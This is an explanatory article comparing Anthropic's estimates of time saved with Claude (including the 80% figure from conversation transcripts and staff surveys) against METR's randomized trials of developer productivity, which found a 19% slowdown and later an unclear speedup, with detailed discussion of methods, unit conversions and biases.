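# Anthropic's productivity estimates and METR's finding that AI slowed developers

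## What Anthropic and METR measured

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems. In 2025 both published estimates of how AI affects the speed of people's work, and the results look incompatible. In July METR reported a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. In November Anthropic estimated that Claude cuts the time a task takes by about 80%.

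METR studies programmers partly because they build AI. If AI tools make AI researchers much faster, AI itself may improve faster, and METR wants to track that. METR has piloted risk assessments with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and these companies have given it access to their models.

Anthropic studies AI use across the whole economy, mainly through the Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. Software samples conversations and sorts them by task using O*NET, a standard catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Earlier reports each drew on seven days of use, but by June 2026 the sampling ran every day (Anthropic, 2026). For a long time the Index covered only which tasks people brought to Claude, not how long those tasks took, so a report that takes five minutes to write counted the same as one that takes five days. Anthropic's *Estimating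 AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) was an attempt to add the missing durations and is the source of the 80% figure.

Anthropic's 80% figure comes from chats on the Claude.ai website and apps, and METR's programmers mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI features. Neither headline number is mainly about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself over many steps. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

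The developers in METR's study mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet inside Cursor, according to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). A competitor's weaker model therefore does not explain why METR's result conflicts with Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic published that estimate some months later, however, and had released newer models by then.

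### Finding the time without AI

An estimate of time saved compares how long a task took with AI to how long it would have taken without it. Only the first can be measured. A programmer who has fixed a bug with Claude, for example, can't fix it afresh without Claude, because she already knows the answer. Every such estimate therefore needs a substitute for the time without AI.

METR's trial compared developers with themselves. Anthropic's estimate instead uses the time a "competent professional" with the right skills and background would need without AI, and that person may be slower or faster than the actual user.

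A randomized trial can estimate how long tasks done with AI would have taken without it, so nobody has to guess. For each task, a coin flip decides whether the developer may use AI. Over enough tasks, the two groups should be alike except for whether AI was allowed, so the average time in the group without AI shows roughly how long the other group would have needed without it. Becker and colleagues also had developers list their tasks before the flip. This matters because AI can raise the number of lines written or changes submitted without any more work getting done (the code may just be wordier).

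The result is an average for the people who agreed to take part and the tasks they put forward. It measures the effect of being allowed to use AI. Developers in the AI group were free to ignore the tools, so the result includes time lost when they used AI and it didn't help. The method also needs people who will do half their work without AI, and METR (2026) reported in February, after a second trial, that such people have become scarce.

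Surveys take far less effort than trials and can cover questions that a trial can't. In early 2026, METR asked technical workers how many copies of themselves, lacking AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. This question is about the value gain, or how much more useful work a person delivers, which may differ a good deal from how much faster they finish each task. But respondents have to imagine how a month without AI would have gone. Even the developers in METR's first trial, who had just worked both with and without AI, believed it had saved them 20% of their time, though the trial measured a slowdown. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson from that trial than the slowdown itself.

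A language model can instead estimate, from the record of a session, how long the same work would have taken a person without AI. Anthropic applied this method to 100,000 conversations on tasks ranging from legal work to menu planning, a range no trial could cover. METR (2026) adopted Anthropic's definition for a small study of its own staff, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts. Because sessions are recorded anyway, transcript-based estimates can track changes in how people use AI without anyone having to give up their tools. But they miss work people did without AI or after closing the chat.

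The time *with* AI isn't always measured either. METR's transcript study approximated it by counting ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Anthropic had Claude estimate the user's minutes from the text of the conversation, so the 80% is calculated from two estimates. The developers in the randomized trial reported their own hours, but they had actually worked those hours.

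### Putting the figures on one scale

The two organizations use different units, which are easy to mix up. Anthropic reports a time saving, the share of the time without AI that is no longer needed:

time saving = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

METR's trials report the change in completion time:

change in completion time = (time with AI ÷ time without AI) − 1

The change in completion time is the time saving with its sign reversed, so a result of −18% means that tasks took 18% less time with AI, even though METR has described such a result as "a speedup of -18%". Other studies give a speedup factor, which is the time without AI divided by the time with AI. A factor above 1 means that work was faster with AI, and a factor below 1 means that it was slower.

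A task that takes 90 minutes without AI is about average for Anthropic's sample and not far from the two-hour average in METR's first trial. Anthropic's estimated 80% time saving would cut it to 18 minutes, a speedup factor of 5. METR's 19% increase would lengthen it to about 107 minutes, a factor of 0.84. Statistical noise in METR's result can't account for a gap that large, since its confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%, or roughly 92 to 125 minutes for this task.

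A third figure needs more care. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who reported an average productivity boost of 50%. It is tempting to read this as half the time, or 45 minutes. But the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked how much more people got done "in the same time". Getting 50% more done in the same time is 1.5 times the output per hour, so the 90-minute task takes 60 minutes and the time saving is 33%. (This assumes that the extra output is the same kind of work as before.)

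On this scale, the results look less clearly divided by organization. Anthropic's two estimates from 2025 imply factors of 5 and 1.5, a more than threefold difference. The lower one, from its staff survey, is less than twice the 0.84 from METR's trial.

Anthropic's own figures differ partly because they cover different work. The staff were judging their productivity as a whole, while the 80% covers only tasks that people took to Claude. METR's transcript study shows how much this can matter with the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code at a speedup factor of 4, then four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the meetings still 4, so the researcher does 20 hours of work in an eight-hour day, a factor of 2.5.

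When the estimated time saving is high, a modest error in it also becomes a large error in the speedup factor. Going from an 80% to a 90% saving doubles the factor from 5 to 10, whereas going from 0% to 10% raises it only from 1 to 1.11. Anthropic's average saving was 80%, which gives a factor of 5, and its median was 84%, which gives 6.25.

Averaging speedup factors can also overstate the overall speedup. Suppose AI shortens two 90-minute tasks, one to 45 minutes and the other to 9. The speedup factors are 2 and 10, which average 6, but the total time falls from 180 minutes to 54, a factor of only 3.3. Averaging the percentage of time saved on each task gives the correct overall saving, 70%, because the tasks are equally long, but it may not when task lengths differ.

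Value gains don't convert into minutes. Someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days has a huge speedup on that task, but may never have wanted the dashboard enough to spend two days on it. METR (2026) argues that the value gain should be at least the speedup on tasks people did before they had AI, and at most the speedup on tasks they do now. Transcripts record the tasks people do now, so by this argument estimates based on them should be high.

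### The main studies

METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) discusses two of the later Anthropic figures. The first comes from a March 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, in which the median self-reported gain in output was fourfold. The second is Anthropic's count of merged code, meaning code added to the company's shared codebase. Contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This count is compared with past output, so nobody has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. But Kwa points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job, and that AI may write longer code for the same function.

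The table lists these figures with the others, roughly in the order of the work they cover. Its last column applies each result to the 90-minute task where that makes sense.

| Study | Period | People | Tools | Method | Headline figure | 90 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues (METR's first trial) | Feb–June 2025 | 16 open-source developers, 246 tasks | Mainly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet | Randomized trial | +19% completion time | 107 min |
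| Anthropic staff survey | Aug 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Claude, mostly Claude Code | Self-report | 50% productivity boost | 60 min |
| METR, second trial | From Aug 2025 | 57 open-source developers, 800+ tasks | Newer tools, including coding agents | Randomized trial | −18% (returning developers), −4% (new ones); METR calls the data unreliable | 74 min; 86 min |
| Anthropic conversation study | Published Nov 2025 | Users in 100,000 conversations | Claude.ai | Transcript-based estimate | 80% time saving | 18 min |
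| METR transcript study | Jan 2026 | 7 METR technical staff | Claude Code | Transcript-based estimate | Speedup factor of about 1.5 to 13 | 60 to 7 min |
| METR worker survey | Feb–Apr 2026 | 349 technical workers | Various; half regularly use Claude Code | Self-report | Median 3x speed, 1.4–2x value | 30 min (speed only) |
| Anthropic staff survey, cited by Kwa | Mar 2026 | Anthropic staff | AI tools at Anthropic | Self-report | Median 4x output | 23 min |
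| Anthropic code count, cited by Kwa | Apr–June 2026 | Anthropic's code contributors | AI tools at Anthropic | Output compared with 2021–2024 | 8x merged code per day | No conversion |

METR has published results on both sides of the apparent dispute. It also found large speedups when it read transcripts or asked people, but warned that these probably overstate the real gain. The method seems to predict the size of a figure better than the organization does, although dates and tools also vary between rows, so the table alone can't separate these influences.

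Two METR publications from November 2026 also contain multiples that look like speedup factors but have other baselines. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. The design avoids the recruitment problem because no one had to work without AI. However, the 1.8 measures the newer model's advantage over the older one and doesn't show how much time either saves compared with no AI.

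METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns a whole company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. That pace also depends on factors such as computing power and staffing, so doubling it does not mean that anyone at Anthropic now finishes a 90-minute task in 45 minutes.

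## Anthropic's case that AI saves large amounts of time

### How Claude arrived at 80%

Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, the Anthropic researchers who produced the 80% estimate, drew their 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai's free and paid plans and included no Claude Code sessions. They gave Claude each transcript with two separate prompts.

For the first prompt, Claude had to estimate how many hours a competent professional with the right tools would need for the tasks it had done. For the second, it had to estimate how many minutes the user had spent, considering how many messages the user wrote, how fast people type, and how long it takes to read an answer and think of the next question. Both times, it had to write a few sentences of reasoning before giving the number.

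Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET tasks and took the median estimate for each task, so that a few extreme estimates would not distort the result. Most tasks showed time savings between 50% and 95%. At the high end, users developed teaching curricula in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would take a professional 4.5 hours, a saving of 96%. Compiling information from reports saved about 95%. Checking diagnostic images saved only 20%, probably because experts already do this quickly.

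Anthropic's estimates are based on how long a competent professional would take, so they may understate the time saved by a shop owner who drafts a contract with Claude and overstate the time saved by a specialist. METR raised the second problem about its own transcript study, in which a model estimated how long tasks would take "experienced software engineers". People mostly work on what they specialize in, so they would probably finish those tasks faster than the average experienced engineer.

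### Checking the estimates against real times

Anthropic first checked whether Claude's estimates were stable. It reworded the description of the professional, ran each version on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share, and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between the versions. So the exact wording makes little difference, but this doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

The more informative test used 1,000 tickets from open-source software projects. A ticket is a short written request to fix a bug or add a feature, and each of these included the developers' estimate of how long it would take and the time they actually spent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only each ticket's title and description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times. A correlation of 1 would mean it had ordered the tickets perfectly by time taken, and 0 would mean its order was no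 better than chance. The developers' own estimates reached only 0.50, even though they knew the code and had seen how long similar jobs took.

That is a respectable result for a model given how little information it had. The developers' lead was larger on a second measure, which also accounts for how far apart the times are. They scored 0.67 and Claude scored 0.46. Showing Claude ten tickets with their true times raised its score on this measure slightly, to 0.48, but lowered its rank correlation to 0.39.

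Neither measure can show whether Claude's time estimates are right on average, because both correlations would be the same if Claude had doubled every estimate. (The second uses logarithms, so doubling every estimate adds the same amount to each value.) Anthropic did find that Claude's estimates were too long for short tickets and too short for long ones, and that Claude tended to overestimate overall.

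The ticket test also covers only estimates of how long software tasks take without AI. Anthropic reports no comparable test of the estimates of how many minutes the user spent, and says it lacks real-world data to validate Claude's estimates. METR had a similar shortage in its transcript study, where it could check its model's estimates against only 34 known times.

### Work outside the chat

The second prompt told Claude to count time spent "implementing suggestions or running code" outside the conversation if it was directly relevant, but Claude can't see that work. A lawyer who spends an hour checking every citation in a memo leaves the same transcript as one who forwards the memo unread. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates don't include the time people spend checking and refining Claude's work, or continuing it in another session, and may therefore overstate the real effect.

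How much this matters is easy to work out for a 90-minute task that takes 18 minutes in the chat:

| Assumption | Time without AI | Time with AI | Time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates are right | 90 min | 18 min | 80% |
| 30 minutes of unseen checking | 90 min | 48 min | 47% |
| 72 minutes of unseen checking | 90 min | 90 min | 0% |
| The task really takes 60 minutes without AI | 60 min | 18 min | 70% |
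| 60 minutes without AI and 30 minutes of unseen checking | 60 min | 48 min | 20% |

Overestimating how long a task takes without AI distorts the estimated saving much less than missing work done after the chat. The saving would vanish only if Claude was wrong by a factor of five, estimating 90 minutes for a task that really takes 18. But half an hour of checking is plausible for a document that would have taken an hour and a half to write. Turning the 80% saving into a slowdown as large as the one in METR's first trial would take about 89 minutes of uncounted work, which seems a lot for a typical chat.

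Savings on long tasks are less sensitive to this extra work. If the teacher spent another hour revising the 4.5-hour curriculum, the saving would still be 74%. For a half-hour task with an 80% saving, 24 minutes of extra work would eliminate the gain.

Anthropic compares its estimate with earlier randomized trials, which found time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases negative ones. It suggests that the gap may be due to unseen work or to the trials' use of older models. Thirty unseen minutes on the 90-minute task would bring the 80% saving into the range of those trials. Anthropic also mentions that anyone who hired a professional instead would have to spend time finding that person and explaining the job, which would make AI's savings larger.

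### Failed tasks and the economy-wide estimate

Tamkin and McCrory used the time saved on individual tasks to calculate that current models could raise US labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years, if the whole economy adopted them within that decade. They did not account for whether Claude had done the tasks properly.

Anthropic (2026) corrected for this in January, in the Economic Index report *Economic primitives*. The new sample had a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Claude now also judged whether it had succeeded at each task, and it judged that it had in 67% of the Claude.ai conversations and 49% of the API records. Each API record holds a single request and answer, so it misses any later correction. When Anthropic scaled down each task's gain by its success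 rate, the 1.8 points fell to 1.2 on the Claude.ai data and 1.0 on the API data.

A second correction accounted for tasks that AI doesn't speed up. A teacher who plans lessons faster, for example, still spends as long in the classroom. If the tasks in a job depend on each other, the slow ones limit the gain from speeding up the others. Under one plausible setting, the two corrections together lowered the estimates to 0.8 and 0.6 points. If workers can instead shift toward the tasks that AI speeds up most, the figure before the success correction rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

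The starting figure of 1.8 points depends heavily on which tasks Anthropic counted. Anthropic included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations, and according to a footnote, it chose this cut-off because it reproduced the earlier result. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the estimate to about 5 points. The January sample is therefore not independent confirmation of the 1.8.

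Anthropic adjusted its economy-wide figure for success rates but did not adjust the 80% time saving. The same correction, which multiplies the logarithm of the speedup factor by the success rate, also works on a single task. For the 90-minute task, a speedup factor of 5 and a success rate of 67% give a corrected factor of about 2.9, so the task takes 31 minutes and the saving falls from 80% to 66%.

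This counts a failure as no gain, but a failure can lose time. Suppose a user spends 18 minutes with Claude on each job, and one time in three gets nothing usable and has to do the job by hand. The average is 18 minutes plus a third of the 90 minutes the job takes by hand, or 48 minutes, and the saving is again 47%. This assumption is harsh, since a failed attempt often leaves something worth keeping. Claude also judges its own success from the same transcripts, so it wouldn't count a mistake that the user discovered the next day as a failure.

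The January report's uncorrected time estimates were even more favorable than those from November. On average, Claude estimated that the Claude.ai tasks would take 3.1 hours without AI and 15 minutes with it, which implies a saving of about 92%. The November average without AI was 1.4 hours. The January figure is a plain average over conversations, which a few very long jobs can pull up, whereas the November study started from the median for each task, so the difference doesn't show that people had started bringing Claude longer jobs.

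Later work on the Economic Index moved away from time savings. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and succeed at them more often, so success rates depend partly on who is using Claude. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) then examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to see how people and Claude divide up decisions and how often sessions succeed. It required verifiable evidence of success, such as passing tests, a stricter standard than a general impression from a chat.

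The June edition of the Index has no new estimate of time saved. In it, Anthropic says that it had previously "lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions" and introduces a survey to help fill the gap. Of about 9,700 respondents, 86% said that AI had made them faster. But they were regular Claude users who chose to answer, and the percentage doesn't show how much faster they felt.

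All of these estimates count only time saved on existing tasks. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces. The estimates would miss such gains, so the economy-wide estimate could also be too low.

### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Surveys can cover what people do after they close a chat, which is the biggest gap in the transcript method. The 50% figure comes from Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers. Anthropic also interviewed 53 of them and analyzed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts, and it published the results that December. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work. They estimated that a year earlier, they had used it in 28% of their work and been 20% more productive as a result. One in seven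 said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

These numbers are less precise than they look. Anthropic's questionnaire offered bands 20 percentage points wide for the share of work involving AI, and respondents had to recall the earlier year.

When Anthropic's engineering organization adopted Claude Code, the number of merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67%, a figure that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review. If every request represented the same amount of work, a 90-minute task would now take 54 minutes, close to the 60 minutes implied by the survey.

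Anthropic says the two figures roughly agree. But the 67% is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so other changes at the company during that time could have contributed. Engineers can also split the same work into more, smaller requests.

The transcripts show staff handing longer stretches of work to Claude Code. Between February and August 2025, its longest run of actions without human input grew from about 10 to 21 on average, while human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Fewer messages may well mean less effort, but the transcripts don't show how long people spent reading code between messages.

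For almost every type of task, survey respondents on average reported spending a little less time and producing considerably more. But some spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude. They described cleaning up its code or struggling to understand code they hadn't written. Others used the extra time to test more thoroughly or to keep working on a problem they would once have given up on. More than half of respondents said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to Claude, so for these engineers, at least, checking is a normal part of using AI.

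Anthropic recruited 68 of the respondents through posts on internal Slack channels and the other 64 by messaging 207 people directly, so enthusiasts and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to take part. All of them worked for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and the first item on the questionnaire was their name. Anthropic warns that they may have exaggerated Claude's benefits for these reasons. It also cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, but argues that its own staff have learned which tasks to give Claude.

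### The larger figures of 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives background on the two larger figures that Kwa discusses, the eightfold rise in merged code and the fourfold gain in output. Code merged per engineer per day was flat for the company's first four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

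Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It says that it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one obvious reason to write more than they need. Its evidence on quality is mostly opinion. Many of its staff thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

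The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, with what they would have produced without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it should exclude most of the extra work people take on just because AI makes it easy. The fourfold figure is therefore easier to interpret as a speedup than the 50% from the earlier survey.

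Anthropic still expects that the true figure was "somewhat lower", since many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the exact definition. It again cites METR's evidence on self-reports. The rise from 1.5 to 4 times the output also does not measure how much the models improved, because the wording changed between the two surveys and the second covered research teams, while the first had included product engineers.

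In October, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) took a more careful approach by following the same employees over time. Output per person rose as people adopted AI agents. Comparing people with their own past output avoids the distortion that would arise if the most productive engineers were also the first to try new tools.

According to a Korean-language summary of the report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the comparison covered 192 engineers who had adopted agents and 74 who had not. Colleagues deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code, which is some evidence that the extra code wasn't worse. But the engineers chose when to adopt agents, as the researchers acknowledge, and someone who starts using them at the beginning of a big coding project would have written more code that month anyway.

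The October report also indicates how much work the agents create for people. Reading everything their Claude agents produce would take even non-technical employees half the working week, so people build tools to monitor the agents instead. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

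## METR's randomized trials: a slowdown, then an unclear speedup

### How the first trial worked

Most of Anthropic's estimates depend on a person or a model guessing how long work would have taken without AI. METR instead paid developers to do some of their work without it. For the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 51 developers filled in an interest form. METR narrowed them to about 20 with long records of work on their projects, and 16 completed tasks.

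The projects were about ten years old on average and had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had typically worked on them for five years. METR paid them $150 an hour and offered no bonus for finishing tasks, because a bonus might have led them to split up their work or lower their standards.

Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, breaking up anything that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. They could use any AI tool or none when AI was allowed, and only non-generative tools such as search engines when it wasn't. They submitted the finished code for review as usual, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported their hours. Together, the developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

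Many studies measure output instead of time. Of the 14 productivity studies in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), five counted lines of code or commits, which are saved sets of changes. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three randomized trials covering 4,867 developers and found that those with an AI code-completion tool finished 26% more tasks, measured by the number of pull requests.

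METR's developers couldn't look faster by splitting up their work or writing longer code, because their tasks existed before the coin flip. The trial even shows how misleading a count of code could have been. With AI allowed, developers wrote 47% more code for each hour that they had expected the work to take, yet they finished later. (The difference in code could be due to chance, with a p-value of 0.16.)

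Even when the task is fixed, developers may do more work with AI, such as adding tests they would otherwise have skipped. But developers who reported doing this were slowed down less than the others. This suggests that extra work did not cause the slowdown, to the extent that their self-reports are reliable.

The coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other group. A plain comparison of average times therefore exaggerates the slowdown, at 34%. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that compares tasks of similar forecast length:

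log(actual time) = α + β × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The change in completion time is e^β − 1, which came to +19%.

### What everyone expected

METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result. They knew how the trial worked, and METR offered them money for accurate answers. This is how the predictions compare with the outcome, again for a task that takes 90 minutes without AI:

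| Source | Change in completion time | 90 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 55 min |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 56 min |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 68 min |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 72 min |
| Measured result | +19% | 107 min |

The developers could judge time reasonably well in general. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They also had some sense of where AI would help. It didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the less they expected it to save, the more it slowed them down. But even after weeks of working with and without AI, they misjudged its overall effect by almost 40 percentage points.

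METR thinks developers' misjudgment of their speed is a sturdier finding than the slowdown itself. The slowdown's confidence interval starts at a 2% slowdown, so the true effect could be close to zero, but even that is far from the 20% saving developers believed they had made. METR considered titling its main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup", but decided to put the slowdown first because it trusted the measurement and didn't want to play down a surprising result.

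The evidence for the misjudgment comes from the same 16 people, though, and more than half of them had never used Cursor before. The misjudgment may be smaller among people who know about it. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group, and METR (2026) suspects that they had the earlier finding in mind.

### Where the time went

Developers usually recorded their screens. METR labeled 143 hours of these recordings in steps of about ten seconds. It then discarded recordings that were badly broken, showed cheating, or differed from the reported time by more than 20%, which left 84 hours from 74 tasks.

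With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They were also idle a little more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%, or about 10 minutes and 4 minutes of the 107-minute task.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, so much of their reviewing produced no code they could use. One reported wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and starting again by hand. Every developer reported having to modify the AI-written code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

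The recordings make the slowdown easier to believe, because they show that the time developers saved on typing and searching went into other work. They can't show what the developers would have done with those minutes otherwise.

### Twenty-one possible explanations

Because the result was so unexpected, METR looked into 21 features of the trial that might explain it.

| METR's assessment | Possible explanations |
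|---|---|
| Probably contributed (5) | Too much optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with their projects; large and complex code; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the trial; untypical tasks; tasks growing with AI; the order in which developers did tasks; who agreed to take part; trading speed for ease; weak first versions that needed fixing after review; below-average skill with AI; waiting for AI; settings and prompts that got too little out of the models |
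| Probably didn't contribute (6) | An unfamiliar code editor; cheating or not using AI; unfinished tasks; flaws in the time measure; the choice of statistical method; outdated models |

Developers were free to work without AI, but according to METR they kept using it because they were over-optimistic about it and didn't notice that it slowed them down. Some may also have accepted slower work because it felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. But METR has mixed reports about whether working with AI took less effort, and lists this explanation as unclear.

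The other four supported explanations are about developers who know their code very well. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of tasks they had done before. One developer who was new to a feature of the version-control program Git estimated AI had saved him three hours, whereas another said an AI agent could never beat the dedicated maintainer of a specialized piece of code. Developers also knew things nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay for older data to work.

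METR's checks on its measurements support the finding of a slowdown. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recorded time and 24% by the developers' own reports. It was 21% when METR excluded everyone who had failed to finish an assigned task. About 12% of the tasks hadn't been through review when the trial ended, so METR also assumed an extra hour of work on all of those in one group and none in the other. The slowdown was still between 14% and 23%.

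Developers chose the order of their tasks, so METR couldn't rule out that they did the tasks without AI when they were fresh, which would make AI look worse than it was. No developers reported doing this. METR also warns that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about any single explanation of the slowdown.

The supported explanations limit how far the result applies. Becker and colleagues say the result is compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that it doesn't show AI slowing down most developers. A quarter of the developers in the study appeared to be faster with AI. The researchers also expected that better models, or better ways of using existing ones, could produce a speedup even in this setting.

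### The second trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025, when developers were starting to use coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller and newer projects. They submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR again used coin flips to decide which ones they could use AI on. It paid the developers $50 an hour, down from $150.

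Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported the results in February. Negative numbers mean that developers were *faster* with AI:

| Group | Change in completion time | Confidence interval | 90 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 74 min (56 to 98) |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 86 min (77 to 98) |

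Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster also doesn't describe the same group of people, because the first figure covers all 16 original developers and the second covers only the ten who came back.

The new developers' smaller estimated speedup is a little surprising. They worked on smaller, newer projects, so they should have gained more from AI if large, mature projects had caused much of the first slowdown. But the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

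Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the trial as evidence of an 18% productivity boost. METR calls the data an unreliable signal, mainly because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part for that reason, and the lower pay probably led more to refuse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

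Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take 90 minutes without AI. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to 30 minutes each. Over all ten, AI reduces the total time from 900 minutes to 600, or by 33%. But if the developer doesn't submit three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the total for the remaining seven falls from 630 minutes to 510, or by only 19%. The coin flip still makes the comparison fair for the submitted tasks, but those tasks are no longer typical of the developer's work.

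Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI for them, and one finished none of those tasks. This is a different problem because it happens after random assignment. If developers give up on the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks they finish without it are easier than the ones they finish with it, and AI looks less useful than it is.

Agents also made it harder to log time. A developer might start an agent on one task and work on something else for half an hour while it runs. Counting that half hour toward both tasks makes AI look slow, and counting only the minutes spent giving instructions makes it look very fast. Some developers told METR it was hard to say how long such tasks had taken.

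METR (2026) concludes that the estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. It bases this partly on conversations with participants, and calls the trial only very weak evidence of how much had changed. It also notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have dropped out, which limits the distortion, although the missing developers may be the heaviest users of AI.

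METR published the data, so others could look for signs of what was missing. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) found that AI reduced completion time by about 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. For the developer who seemed to gain the most, it was 25%.

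TFD then made a rough correction by assuming that half of the relevant tasks and developers are missing and that they resemble the ones in the sample with the largest gains. This raises the overall reduction to about 20%, which TFD offers as an illustration rather than a best guess. The 90-minute task would then take 72 minutes. The reduction is still far smaller than the 80% saving in Anthropic's study of chats, but the calculation can't allow for gains larger than any in the sample, and the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks described a saving of 90%.

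### Later randomized trials

METR considered several ways to fix the design. It could run shorter trials at higher pay, so that more people would agree to work without AI. It could assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks but make recruitment even harder. Or it could give everyone the same task. The pilot that METR published in November 2026 gave everyone the same task, but it compared two Claude models, so it doesn't update the 19% figure.

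*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) describes a registered trial that also uses set tasks. The researchers plan to score how well people complete the tasks with and without AI, and to run the same models on every task without a human. Comparing the scores would show how much the person adds, which METR's trials couldn't show.

Studying people who haven't started using agents also avoids the recruitment problem, since they have nothing to give up. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that began in March 2026, in which 400 randomly chosen researchers could use Claude Code free for two months. Over half a year, they started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but didn't submit or post more papers.

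Six months is a short time to produce a research paper, so more may follow. Using an agent could also have a larger effect than being offered one, because many of the 400 made little use of AI. For instance, 42% used it for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Still, a new project is only a first step, and the trial didn't measure how long any piece of work took.

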